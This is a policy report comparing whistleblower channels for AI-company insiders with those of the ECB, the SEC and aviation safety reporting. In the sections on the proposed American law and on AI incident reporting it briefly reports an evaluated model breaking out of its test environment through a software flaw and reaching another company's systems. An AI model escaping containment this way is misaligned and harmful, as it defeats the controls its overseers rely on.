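AIWI surveyed people who work at leading AI companies in 2025 and quoted two of them when it welcomed the AI Office's inbox that November. One wanted a dedicated channel where people could "feel certain" that they were allowed to share information. The other thought such a channel would make whistleblowing a normal procedure.

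Both answers are plausible, and better encryption would not solve the problem described in the first. But AIWI published the quotations without the number of respondents or the questions, so readers cannot tell from them how common these views are. People who answer a whistleblowing organisation's survey are also probably more interested in the subject than their colleagues. AIWI had advised on the inbox, which gave it a reason to choose favourable answers.

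AIWI promises not to record respondents' IP addresses in the questionnaire it developed with Coventry University, and to store contact details separately from the answers. In surveys of this kind, such measures protect respondents but also make it harder to confirm that they work where they say they do.

Insiders' actions may be more informative than their survey answers. AIWI counted sixteen cases between March 2025 and February 2026 in which insiders raised concerns about AI safety anonymously through journalists. It could count only cases that became public, so the number does not show whether insiders prefer journalists to regulators or to their own companies.

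### The company first or the regulator first

The engineer may report to her company, to the AI Office, or to both at once.

Her company could act much faster than the AI Office. If someone left out the twelfth test by mistake, a colleague could correct the file the same afternoon. If the test had a fault, the people who ran it could explain it to her in ten minutes, while the AI Office might need weeks to find an expert. If a released model were helping people attack power grids today, she would want to tell whoever could switch the feature off.

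In *Call on AI companies publish your whistleblowing policies*, AIWI and its allies also argue for good internal channels on the grounds that employees will try the company first whatever anyone advises. When its channel fails, the company loses the chance to fix the problem early and the public hears of it late.

A company's interests may conflict with those of an insider who reports internally. The National Whistleblower Center, an American non-profit, advises insiders to be wary of internal channels, especially those run by a legal department. It points out that company lawyers must act in the company's interest and need not pass her report on to the government. They might also claim that their discussions of her report are privileged, which could keep useful evidence out of a later retaliation case.

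AIWI supports the warning with two figures from the US financial regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). In 2021, 75% of the people behind the SEC's successful cases had reported internally first. Of the retaliation cases that the SEC documented, 95% involved people who had done so. How strongly these figures support the warning depends on how many people report internally in the first place.

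If 75% of all whistleblowers went to their employer first, their risk of retaliation would be about six times that of other whistleblowers, calculated as (95 ÷ 75) ÷ (5 ÷ 25). But the Society of Professional Journalists puts the share who first try to solve the problem internally at more than 95%. At exactly 95%, the result would be (95 ÷ 95) ÷ (5 ÷ 5), or 1, meaning that reporting internally would make no difference to the risk. The figures come from different groups of people, so neither result is reliable. Internal reporting probably still carries more risk, since an employer can hardly punish someone for a report it doesn't know about.

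The order of the two reports matters more than these averages. If the engineer writes to the AI Office first, she can still report internally a month later, but she cannot take back an internal report, even an anonymous one. Once she reports internally, the company knows that someone is worried about the twelfth test and can look up the four people who opened both files. When the AI Office later sends a carefully broad question about cybersecurity tests, the company will guess what prompted it and will have had time to tidy its records.

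This argument is much weaker if she has already objected in meetings. Her manager will suspect her anyway, so a formal internal report adds little risk. It may even help her by turning a complaint that a German court might ignore into one that the law protects. She should keep a copy of the acknowledgement.

Where to report first also depends a lot on who left the test out. AIWI suggests asking how likely it is that senior management does not know about the problem. If a junior colleague forgot a line in a table, the managers will probably be glad to hear of it. If the head of testing told the team to drop the test, a report to the company may reach the person who gave the order or someone who approved it, so the AI Office is the better first choice. If the insider does not know who was responsible, the AI Office is still safer, unless people could come to harm while she waits.

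Before she reports to anyone, the engineer may be able to find out more through AIWI's Third Opinion service, which lets insiders put anonymous questions to independent experts without disclosing confidential information. She could ask whether a certain kind of fault would normally justify leaving a test out of the documentation. If the answer is yes, she may not need to report. The question should be general enough that the experts, who may know people at her company, do not recognise the test.

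### The proposed American law

The United States has no federal law written for whistleblowers at AI companies. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. In June 2026 he and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical rules as an amendment to the annual defence bill. A broader bipartisan draft, the Great American AI Act, also contains whistleblower protections. Congress had adopted none of these proposals by 20 August 2026, when Sayidali and colleagues reviewed them.

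Grassley's bill would protect employees who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if the company has broken no law. The signatories of the 2024 letter had asked for this, and it goes further than the Directive, which requires a reasonable belief that there is a breach. The bill would also stop companies from making employees agree in advance to settle disputes over this protection in private arbitration. The version in the defence bill would cover contractors as well.

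Sayidali and colleagues illustrate the difference with an incident at OpenAI. During a cybersecurity evaluation, a model broke out of its test environment through an unknown software flaw and reached the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a site where developers share models. It is unclear whether current American law would have protected an employee who foresaw this and warned a government body. Grassley's bill would have given that employee a strong claim, without requiring them to name a law that the company was about to break.

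## Finance: the ECB's breach reports and the SEC's paid tips

Financial regulators have dealt with insiders for much longer than the AI Office has, and two of them publish figures on the results. The European Central Bank (ECB) offers confidentiality to people who send it reports about banks, and the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) offers its informants both confidentiality and money.

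### Reporting a bank to the ECB

The ECB directly supervises 112 large banking groups, and national authorities supervise the smaller banks. Article 23 of the 2013 regulation that set up this system, the Single Supervisory Mechanism, requires the ECB to provide effective ways to report breaches of banking rules. These must protect both the people who report and the people they accuse.

The rules reproduced in the legal database Better Regulation (2014) allow anyone with reasonable grounds to report in good faith, even about the ECB itself. The person reporting needs no professional connection to the bank.

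The ECB accepts anonymous reports through a mailbox that EQS Group runs and that works like the AI Office's. On its page *Whistleblowing*, the ECB warns whistleblowers about work devices and file properties.

A small unit reads each report and decides which authority should deal with it, but does not investigate. It forwards the report, or parts of it, to the responsible supervisors with a note on the relevant points. According to the ECB's privacy statement, the note leaves out the reporter's personal data unless the reporter explicitly consents or a court orders disclosure, and the ECB may use the Commission's own machine translation. The AI Office could also use it to translate reports, instead of EQS's AI features.

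Article 37 of the ECB's framework regulation forbids the ECB to reveal a reporter's identity without explicit consent "unless such disclosure is required by a court order". This is stronger than the AI Office's promise because it is binding law, whereas the AI Office adopted its standard voluntarily. Its exception is also narrower, since the one the AI Office took from the Whistleblower Directive can rest on legal obligations other than court orders. The 2013 regulation also keeps confidential information out of the file that an accused bank may read, while an AI company's outside advisers can by default read everything.

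The ECB's online form has a separate question on whether the reporter agrees to have their name shared with a national authority. Even if they agree, the authority must explain why it needs the name, and the ECB must find the reasons relevant and proportionate. Consent given on the form is much clearer than the consent a company's lawyers might infer from an upload to the AI Office.

The special protection covers only reports of breaches of the banking rules that the ECB and national supervisors enforce. Many people mistakenly report banks to the ECB for misleading customers, and they get only its ordinary data protection.

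### What the ECB does with the reports

The ECB received 355 reports in 2023, 421 in 2024 and 416 in 2025. Only 165 of the 2025 reports (40%) alleged a breach of the relevant rules, up from 30% in 2024. Of those 165, 155 fell within the ECB's own remit. Most of the other 2025 reports concerned matters such as consumer protection.

Four fifths of the alleged breaches within its remit concerned how banks were run, including risk controls and the suitability of managers. (The anonymous letter that Barclays' chief executive tried to trace, about a senior hire, was a complaint of this kind.)

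In 2025, 38% of the ECB's main investigative steps were internal assessments based on documents it already had, which it could do without alerting the bank. Another 35% were requests to the bank for documents or explanations, 24% were requests for an internal audit or an inspection, and 3% were interviews with the accused. The AI Office will probably have to ask its companies for information more often, because it has supervised them for a much shorter time and therefore has fewer documents to start from.

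The ECB's *Annual Report on whistleblowing activities in the SSM in 2025* includes the national authorities' figures. Together, the authorities received 592 relevant reports, about half of them through anonymous online tools. Slightly more than half came from people who appeared to have no inside information. About a fifth of the reports were passed between the ECB and a national authority, so more officials may have seen them than the reporters expected.

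Investigations made up 82% of the follow-up measures, orders or other supervisory measures 16%, and enforcement or sanctioning proceedings 2%. A bank supervisor mainly wants the bank to fix the problem and can often achieve that without a fine, so the low share of enforcement proceedings is less discouraging than it looks. But the percentages are shares of the measures, not of the reports, so they can't be used to work out how many reports led to any change.

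Professional secrecy prevents the ECB from telling people the outcome of their reports, so they may never learn it. The ECB refers them to the yearly summary instead. The AI Office has promised feedback within three months, which is better for someone deciding whether to pursue the matter further.

### How the SEC rewards a tip

Congress created the SEC's whistleblower programme in 2010 through the Dodd-Frank Act. According to the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), the agency rewards people who volunteer original information that leads to a successful case with more than $1 million in monetary sanctions. The whistleblowers in a case share 10% to 30% of the money the SEC collects.

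The SEC normally pays the full 30% when it expects that amount to be $5 million or less. In larger cases it pays more for important information and for help during the investigation, and less to people who took part in the wrongdoing or waited too long to report it. Reporting internally first is optional but can raise the award.

The SEC pays awards from a fund financed by wrongdoers' payments, and a whistleblower receives nothing unless the SEC collects money. In 2025 it granted an award to someone who had explained complicated transactions and identified witnesses, but it could not pay because it had not collected any money.

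### Anonymous through a lawyer

Anyone can send the SEC an anonymous tip, but anonymous tipsters can claim a reward only if they have a lawyer.

A whistleblower who wants to stay anonymous shows her lawyer her identity card and signs the SEC's form under penalty of perjury. The lawyer keeps the signed form and sends the SEC a version without her name, certifying that she is a real person and that, to the lawyer's knowledge, the form is complete and correct. SEC staff then direct their questions to the lawyer. She must agree in advance that the lawyer will hand over the signed form if the SEC suspects her of deliberately lying.

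Officials at the AI Office cannot tell whether an anonymous message in their inbox comes from an engineer, a competitor or a crank. SEC staff do not know an anonymous engineer's name either, but they know that a lawyer who could lose their licence for lying has checked who she is.

She has to give the SEC her name before it pays her. By then the case that earned the reward has normally ended, so the company no longer needs the evidence to defend itself. The SEC also blacks out identifying details in the award decisions it publishes. In its annual report, the SEC says that an award of more than $4.5 million went to people who exposed "their employer's misrepresentations concerning an investment project", but it does not name the employer. The AI Office could advertise its successes in the same way.

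If the SEC learns her name earlier, Section 21F of the Securities Exchange Act forbids it to disclose information that could reasonably be expected to identify her, unless it must disclose that information to a defendant in public proceedings. She could lose her anonymity if the SEC needed her as a witness, or if a judge decided the company could not defend itself without knowing who accused it. American judges usually let the government withhold an informant's name unless the defendant has a strong need for it. The SEC may also share information that identifies her with other authorities, including foreign ones, and prosecutors may use it in criminal cases.

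The exception resembles an AI company's right of access to the file, and the SEC, like the AI Office, cannot promise absolute secrecy. Using a lawyer helps because the SEC cannot disclose a name it does not have, but the content of a report can still identify the whistleblower.

### Tips and payments

The SEC received about 27,000 whistleblower tips in the year to September 2025. Two people sent about 12,000 of them, leaving about 15,000 from everyone else. The same two had sent over 14,000 the year before. News reports sometimes give a much larger number, such as the record 53,753 that the law firm Orrick (2026) mentions, but this includes complaints and referrals of every kind.

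The yearly awards have varied widely. *SEC Annual Report Confirms Decline in Whistleblower Award Payments* (Sadoudi, 2026) gives the totals up to 2025, and *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026* (Smoak, 2026) gives those for the latest year.

| Year to 30 September | People awarded | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 68 | about $600 million | $8.8 million |
| 2024 | 47 | $255 million | $5.4 million |
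| 2025 | 48 | $60 million | $1.3 million |
| 2026 | 65 | $158 million | $2.4 million |

The averages don't show how uneven the payments are. Nearly 90% of the money awarded by early August 2026 had gone to three people, according to Wang (2026), in *SEC Whistleblower Awards in FY 2026 Reach Historic Low in Average Size*. Whistleblower Network News' *SEC Denies All Whistleblower Awards in First Quarter of 2026* reported that the agency refused all 24 claims it decided in the last three months of 2025. In fiscal 2025, it refused 275 people and rewarded 48, or about one in seven. Most people who send a tip never make a claim, because their tip does not lead to a large enough case.

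Awards may fall again, since they depend on what the SEC collects. The SEC (2026) obtained orders for $1.095 billion in the year to September 2026. Excluding the part that another court had already deemed satisfied, the total was $860 million, down from about $2.7 billion on a similar basis the year before. Any effect on awards will take time to appear, because the SEC often pays them years after the tip.

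### Whether rewards bring better reports

Koivula and Koch credit the SEC's programme with more than $6.3 billion in sanctions since 2010. This total shows that whistleblowers contributed to large cases, but not that they came forward for the money.

Better evidence comes from the False Claims Act, an American law that lets people sue companies for defrauding the government and keep part of the money recovered. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. Employees exposed 41% of the cases in health care, where the government pays many of the bills and such lawsuits are common, and 14% in industries where employees could not sue this way. Health care also differs from other industries in other ways, so the reward may explain only part of the gap.

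Aiyesha Dey, Jonas Heese and Gerardo Pérez-Cavazos (2021) reduced this difficulty by comparing American court districts whose case law made the rewards more or less attractive. Where the rewards were more attractive, whistleblowers filed more lawsuits. The government also investigated for longer, joined a larger share of the lawsuits and settled a larger share. If the money had attracted mainly weak claims, those shares should have fallen.

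In a 2014 note to parliament, Britain's FCA and Prudential Regulation Authority concluded that rewarding whistleblowers would be unlikely to bring them more or better information. They noted that the American system pays only a few people and is expensive to run. They also feared that rewards would undermine internal channels, tempt people to let wrongdoing grow before reporting it, and make witnesses less credible in court. Most research on the American programmes came later or concerned lawsuits rather than tips to a regulator, so the regulators' view of the evidence is now dated, but their concerns about incentives are still relevant.

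The SEC's rules address some of these concerns. The SEC can raise an award for someone who used the internal channel, and in 2025 it reduced eight awards because people had waited unreasonably long to report. It can also bar people who make frivolous claims, and it barred five that year. A defence lawyer can still ask a witness how much she hopes to earn.

Rewards can also discourage people who would have reported for moral reasons. In experiments with over 2,000 employees, Yuval Feldman and Orly Lobel (2010) found that rewards could be unnecessary, or even counterproductive, when people already felt strongly that the conduct was wrong. Many AI insiders who have spoken out seem to have felt that way. Kokotajlo put his OpenAI equity at risk, so he was clearly not after a reward. But a colleague who shared his concerns and had a mortgage might need a reward to come forward.

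### When an AI company's secret concerns investors

The SEC enforces securities law, not AI law. An AI insider can use its programme if the company, or someone acting for it, has broken securities law, most obviously by misleading investors about something important. The company does not have to be on a stock exchange, because the main anti-fraud rule also applies when a private company sells shares to investors, as AI companies do to pay for their computers.

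The missing test would not be enough by itself. Suppose the engineer's company told investors that it had given the European authorities the results of every safety test, even though managers knew about the missing twelfth test. That statement would be false, and it would probably matter to investors because the AI Office can fine the company or restrict the model. If the company had told investors nothing about its tests, her case would be much weaker. The US Supreme Court held in 2024 that pure silence does not breach the part of the anti-fraud rule on misleading statements, but that an omission can if it turns something else the company has said into a half-truth.

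An insider in Dublin could claim a reward from the SEC. Germany, Italy and the United Kingdom were among the foreign countries from which the SEC received the most tips in 2025, and about a fifth of the awards in 2021 went to people outside the United States, according to AIWI. But the SEC pays only for its own cases and related ones brought by other American authorities. If the European Commission fined her employer €15 million because of her report, she would receive no share of the fine.

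### The complaint about OpenAI's agreements

The best-known complaint to the SEC about an AI company concerned OpenAI's contracts with its staff. In July 2024, The Washington Post reported on a letter in which whistleblowers asked the agency's chair, Gary Gensler, to investigate the contracts. The complaint did not allege that anyone had misled investors, and OpenAI was a private company.

According to the letter, the contracts required employees to get OpenAI's consent before disclosing confidential information to federal authorities, and to waive whistleblower rewards. The ban on criticising the company, which also appeared in its exit agreements, had no exception for reports to the SEC. The whistleblowers asked the SEC to examine all the contracts, fine OpenAI for each improper one, and have it inform current and former employees of their rights.

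They relied on SEC Rule 21F-17, which forbids impeding anyone from reporting possible breaches of securities law to the agency, including by enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The SEC does not have to show that the contract kept anyone quiet. In 2023 it fined Monolith Resources, a private energy company, $225,000 for making departing employees waive their right to whistleblower rewards, although it knew of no one the clause had stopped from reporting.

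OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to make protected disclosures and that it had already removed non-disparagement terms from its exit papers. The SEC does not appear to have announced an outcome. OpenAI's published policy now lets staff go to an authority without telling the company first. The complaint may have contributed to this, but press coverage and pressure from former employees could also explain it.

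The AI Office has no comparable rule. The Whistleblower Directive makes such clauses unenforceable against protected reporters and obliges member states to penalise attempts to hinder reporting. But if a company forbade its staff to write to the AI Office, a national authority or court would have to enforce those protections, and might be unable to if the contract was Californian.

### Writing to both Brussels and Washington

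AIWI argues that Americans who report to the AI Office do not automatically forfeit protection under the SEC's programme, though they need to follow a separate procedure to get it. It cites no legal authority for this. The argument is correct, since nothing in the SEC's rules disqualifies people for contacting a foreign regulator, but a report to the AI Office does not itself give them that protection.

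Suppose the engineer's colleague in San Francisco sends the log of the twelfth test to the AI Office, and his employer finds out and dismisses him. In *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018), the US Supreme Court held that the Dodd-Frank Act protects only people who have reported to the SEC. The Act would protect him only if he had written to the SEC about a possible breach of securities law before he was dismissed.

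He could also lose the reward by delaying. If he had first told another American authority or his company's compliance department, he would have 120 days to tell the SEC and still keep his original date. The rule does not mention foreign regulators, so if he went to one first, a colleague who contacted the SEC in the meantime could have the earlier date. The SEC's report also lists failure to submit the information to the SEC itself as a reason for refusing an award.

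AIWI does not mention a more serious risk, which is that the colleague's employer could sue him for sending the same log to the AI Office, even if he keeps his protection for what he told the SEC. American law gives people immunity if they disclose a trade secret in confidence to a federal, state or local official, or to a lawyer, in order to report a suspected breach of the law, but this does not cover disclosures to officials in Brussels. He should first show the log to a lawyer, which the immunity covers, and ask whether a description without the log would be enough for the AI Office.

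If the engineer in Dublin wrote only to the SEC, she might receive a reward but have no protection against dismissal. The Whistleblower Directive protects reports to national authorities and EU bodies, and the SEC is neither. In 2014, an American appeals court refused to apply the Dodd-Frank ban on retaliation to a compliance officer at Siemens in China, because the ban does not extend abroad. It would be safer for her to send the AI Office the same information before or at the same time, although two regulators asking about the same test would make it easier for the company to guess that someone had talked.

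### What the AI Office has adopted and what it lacks

The AI Office's channel resembles the ECB's in its platform, its small receiving team and its rule that officials may not share a reporter's identity without the reporter's consent. Like the SEC, it accepts reports from anywhere in the world. It lacks the ECB's binding rule on confidentiality, which the EU could copy almost word for word into the AI Act or one of its implementing regulations.

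The SEC's rewards would be harder to copy. At the same rates, a €15 million fine would earn the reporter between €1.5 million and €4.5 million, which could make up for lost shares. But the Commission probably couldn't pay out part of a fine without new EU legislation. The AI Office also prefers to settle problems through dialogue, so a successful report might lead a company to correct its documentation after a few meetings, leaving no fine to share. Paying reporters' legal costs would suit the AI Office better because the payment wouldn't depend on a fine.

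The AI Office could give lawyers a formal role without new legislation. The engineer can already write through a lawyer, but the AI Office has no published procedure for the lawyer to confirm, without naming her, that she works on the company's tests. With such a procedure, officials would have more reason to trust her report, and they could reach her through the lawyer if she lost her password. She would have to find a lawyer willing to work for little or nothing, because no reward would cover the fee.

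Publishing statistics would be easiest. The AI Office supervises far fewer large model developers than the ECB supervises banks, so a breakdown by company or type of breach might expose a whistleblower. It would be safer to publish yearly totals of the reports received, those within the office's remit, and those that led officials to ask a company for information. Insiders could then see whether the AI Office acts on what it receives.

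## Aviation: reports used to learn and not to punish

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Dulles Airport near Washington flew into a mountaintop in cloud, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. United told its own pilots, but there was no system for telling pilots at other airlines, as NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) recounts.

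The United pilots knew that a procedure was easy to misread and that they had misread it. They were not whistleblowers in the usual sense, because they had nobody to accuse. Aviation regulators have spent fifty years encouraging people to report such problems, and most of the reports concern a hazard or the reporter's own mistake.

### From the pilot's form to the public database

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses American pilots and can suspend their licences for mistakes, set up a safety reporting programme in 1975. It recognised that its enforcement role "would discourage the aviation community from trusting and using the new program", according to *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, an article from the pilots' association AOPA. The FAA therefore asked NASA, which does aviation research and does not punish pilots, to receive the reports. NASA has run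 the system since April 1976, and the FAA helps pay for it.

A pilot who reports to NASA gives her name and contact details on a strip at the top of the form. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describes how the report is then handled. Two analysts read it within five working days. The staff are experienced pilots, controllers and mechanics, and may telephone her if something is unclear. If the hazard looks urgent, they send a warning without identifying details to whoever can fix it. NASA stamps the strip with the date, returns it to her as a receipt and keeps no copy. The analysts remove other details that could identify people or companies, and combine reports of the same event. The most useful reports go into a public database, and NASA destroys the originals.

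Many of the reported hazards involve no rule violation. In 2023 NASA passed on a warning about taxiway markings at Los Angeles airport. The airport replied that the area met the standards, but said it would repaint, enlarge and move an X marking so that pilots would not mistake the closed pavement for a taxiway.

NASA received 106,087 reports in 2023 and had received over 2.3 million in all by April 2026. It says it now generally gets more than 10,000 a month, though its count for February 2026 was 8,846. That month it issued 36 alerts, about one for every 250 reports.

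### What the pilot gets in return

The FAA does not ask NASA for the reports, and a binding American regulation forbids it to use them to punish anyone under its general flight rules. But it may learn of the same mistake from another source, such as an air traffic controller. It can then still find that the pilot broke a rule. Under the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), it will not fine her or suspend her licence if she meets four conditions:

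- she broke the rule inadvertently
- the case involves no crime or accident, and does not show that she is unqualified
- the FAA has not found her in breach of its rules in the previous five years
- she can prove that she reported to NASA within ten days of the violation, or of when she learned or should have learned of it

The stamped strip is her proof. The waiver is limited, because the finding stays on her record and could make her ineligible for a waiver next time. The waiver is also FAA policy, set out in a circular that does not have the force of law.

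NASA keeps reports confidential unless they describe a crime or an accident. It sends reports of crimes to the Department of Justice and the FAA, and reports of accidents to the FAA and the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, without removing the names. NASA tells people not to send it such reports.

### Why NASA gives the name back

NASA no longer has a name to disclose once it returns the strip to the pilot, so she has to trust its staff only until then. If NASA instead kept the strips in a safe and promised to keep it shut, a judge could order NASA to open it, a thief could break in, or a later administrator could change the policy.

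The FAA wrote in 2021 that there had been no breach of confidentiality under NASA's management of the reporting system. The FAA is not neutral, because it wants pilots to use the system, and it could not have counted breaches that nobody noticed. Still, if any of the more than two million reports had led to a pilot losing her licence, she would probably have told her union.

Once NASA has returned the pilot's name, it can no longer ask her questions or warn her of a danger. Stanley Adams won his case because the Commission had failed to warn him, and an authority that no longer had his name could not have warned him. The AI Office's inbox avoids this problem, since officials can write to the engineer in Dublin without knowing who she is.

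But the AI Office keeps her report, whereas NASA destroys the original. NASA can do this because nobody will need the original as evidence. If the AI Office deleted the log of the twelfth test, it could lose its proof that the company had left a test out.

### The European rules

European law relies more on limiting what the recipient of a report may do than on having a separate recipient. *Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* (2014), which has applied since November 2015, lets each country choose its civil aviation authority, its accident investigators or another independent body to receive reports. The civil aviation authority usually also issues licences and enforces the rules.

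Pilots, air traffic controllers, ground handlers and the people who design, build or maintain aircraft must report events that may pose a significant risk to safety, normally to their employer and within 72 hours. The employer then has 72 hours to inform the authority. Anyone can report other hazards voluntarily.

A duty to report also gives the reporter a justification. An engineer at an aircraft manufacturer who reports a cracked part is doing what the law requires and what her colleagues expect. The Regulation protects her even though reporting is part of her job, whereas the courts have so far read the German whistleblower act as not protecting people who report as part of their job.

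National databases may not contain the names or addresses of the reporter or of anyone she mentions. Within her company, only the people who handle reports may see these details, unless an investigation makes wider access absolutely necessary. The Regulation calls a record without names "disidentified" and uses "anonymised" only for one that also lacks any clue to who was involved. A database entry without names still normally includes the date and place, and often the aircraft's registration and call sign, so anyone with the airline's roster could work out who was flying.

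The Regulation therefore also bars authorities and companies from using the information to attribute blame or liability, or for any purpose other than safety. If a country learns of an unintended breach only through a report, it must not start proceedings over the breach unless its criminal law requires otherwise. An employer may not penalise the reporter or anyone she mentions because of what she reported. Victims can still sue for damages under national law.

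Aviation rules also protect the people a report mentions, whereas the Whistleblower Directive protects the reporter and her helpers but not the manager she accuses. In aviation, a mechanic can report a colleague's mistake without expecting the colleague to lose his job over it, which makes it easier to report a friend.

### Honest mistakes and gross negligence

These rules are based on "just culture", which the Regulation defines as a culture in which people are not punished for acts or decisions "commensurate with their experience and training", but gross negligence, wilful violations and destructive acts are not tolerated. The protection does not cover wilful misconduct. It also does not cover a manifest, severe and serious disregard of an obvious risk, together with a profound failure to take the care evidently required, if this causes foreseeable damage or seriously compromises safety.

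A mechanic who fits the wrong bolt because two bolts look alike should not be punished, and the airline should store the bolts in separate drawers. A mechanic who skips an inspection and signs that he carried it out has no protection. It is harder to judge a mechanic who skips a step at the end of a double shift because everyone on his team does. His employer may call this wilful, even if he saw no other way to finish the work on time. Companies must write internal rules on just culture after consulting staff representatives, and each country must appoint a body to which staff can complain. Such cases are still hard to judge, particularly after an accident, when the risk looks obvious to everyone.

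Europe has another channel for suspected malpractice, a confidential reporting service run by EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency. The service's team does not pass a reporter's identity to national authorities or companies. *Introduction to Occurrence Reporting* (Poralla, 2026), a presentation to the industry, labels this service "whistleblowing" and lists it separately from the database of ordinary reports. The AI Office's inbox resembles this service much more than it resembles NASA's system.

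### How many reports Europe gets, and what is missing

The European database received 291,458 reports in 2019, up from just over 200,000 in 2015, according to the European Commission's *Evaluation of Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* (2021). Growth in air traffic alone does not explain the increase. Reports have also risen since 2019 in Switzerland, which contributes to the database without being an EU member. Its aviation office, FOCA, attributes this mainly to a better reporting culture, more commercial traffic and the disruption of GPS signals near conflict zones. An increase in reports can therefore reflect greater danger, more willingness to report or more flights.

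Nobody knows how many events go unreported. In the Commission's survey, 45 of 71 respondents believed the system collected all events that endanger safety. But officials were the largest group of respondents, and industry representatives said some events were missing. In a workshop, 23 of 25 industry representatives said it was unclear what happened to a report after it reached the authority. The Commission found that the lack of feedback made people less willing to report.

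People may also stay quiet for financial reasons. EASA has warned that insecure contracts and commercial pressure may deter crews from reporting fatigue, according to Aviation Today's *EASA Report Exposes Safety Reporting Divide And Rising Aircrew Fatigue Concerns*. A pilot whose contract is ending may doubt that a legal ban on retaliation will get it renewed.

The legal protection was incomplete when the Commission reviewed it. Officials occasionally entered personal data in the database by mistake. Only some countries had appointed the body that hears complaints, and only 4 of 31 industry participants knew whether their country had one. Seven countries had some arrangement with their judicial authorities on using reports in court. The Commission nevertheless found that people used the database only for safety. It thought the Regulation had probably helped reduce accidents, but could not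 separate its effect from that of other measures.

### Whether this would work for AI

An AI company can have a near miss like United's. When one of OpenAI's models broke out of its test environment, every other developer running similar tests had reason to want the details. An engineer who sees a model nearly do this could help other companies by reporting it, even if nobody broke a rule. Some failures probably recur across companies, since developers use similar training methods and software to contain their models.

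Hiding who wrote a report is much harder in AI than in aviation. The pilots who report to NASA are among hundreds of thousands of people who fly similar aircraft on similar routes, so a report about a confusing taxiway could come from almost any of them. Only a few companies build the largest AI models. Removing a company's name from a report hides little if only one company has a model that behaves as the report describes, and only a few people within that company may know about the incident.

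The AI Office also has both roles that the FAA and NASA divided. It receives reports and is part of the Commission, which imposes the fines. The European aviation rules suggest that one authority can do both if the law restricts its use of reports. But the AI Office invites reports of infringements so that it can act on them. If it promised never to use them against a company, the engineer would have little reason to report.

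Her own case could fall on either side of the just culture line, depending on why the twelfth test was left out of the documentation. If a colleague forgot to copy it in, aviation's approach would suit everyone. He could report his mistake, the company could correct the file, and other companies could check theirs. If the head of testing told the team to leave the test out because the result was embarrassing, the omission would be wilful, and neither the American nor the European aviation rules would excuse it.

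A waiver would also have to work differently, because the FAA waives penalties for individual pilots, whereas the AI Act's fines fall on the company. A waiver for a company that reports its own failure would be more like the leniency the Commission gives cartel members who confess, and an engineer who reported the failure would still need protection from her employer.

### Proposals for AI incident reporting

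For some years, researchers have suggested that AI incident reporting borrow from aviation. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), by Miles Brundage and many co-authors, recommended that developers share more information about AI incidents. It noted that a company acting alone bears the disadvantages of disclosure while its competitors learn from it. The same year, Sean McGregor presented the AI Incident Database, which was modelled on aviation's databases. It draws mainly on press coverage and other public sources, so it contains little about near misses inside companies. In 2024 Ren Bin Lee Dixon and Heather Frase, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, proposed a system that would combine mandatory, voluntary and citizen reports.

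California has adopted part of this idea. SB 53 requires developers of the largest models to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which must publish anonymised yearly summaries from 2027. The law exempts the reports from public records requests but does not waive penalties in return for reporting.

Companies have reasons to resist a broader system. A report could become evidence in a lawsuit, and an exact account of how a model escaped its test environment could help someone repeat the escape. Removing names, as NASA does, only partly addresses the legal concern, because a lawyer may still recognise the incident. To address the risk of repetition, the recipient of the reports would have to share some lessons only with developers.

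One argument against too much secrecy is that a company could report a failure just before the authorities discovered it and claim a waiver, and the public might never learn which company was responsible. The FAA's conditions would help, especially the ten-day limit and the exclusion of deliberate violations. But AI companies partly lack a motive that pilots have for reporting. Pilots fly the same routes as the people they warn, and a colleague's report may save their own lives, whereas an AI company that warns its competitors may mainly save them money.

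A separate recipient could be useful even without a waiver. An independent body could question the engineer, check that she works where she says, and pass the AI Office a short lead without her name or her log, so the AI Office would have no original document to show the company. But if the body were neither a competent authority nor an EU body, a report to it might not count as external reporting under the Whistleblower Directive, and she could lose her protection.
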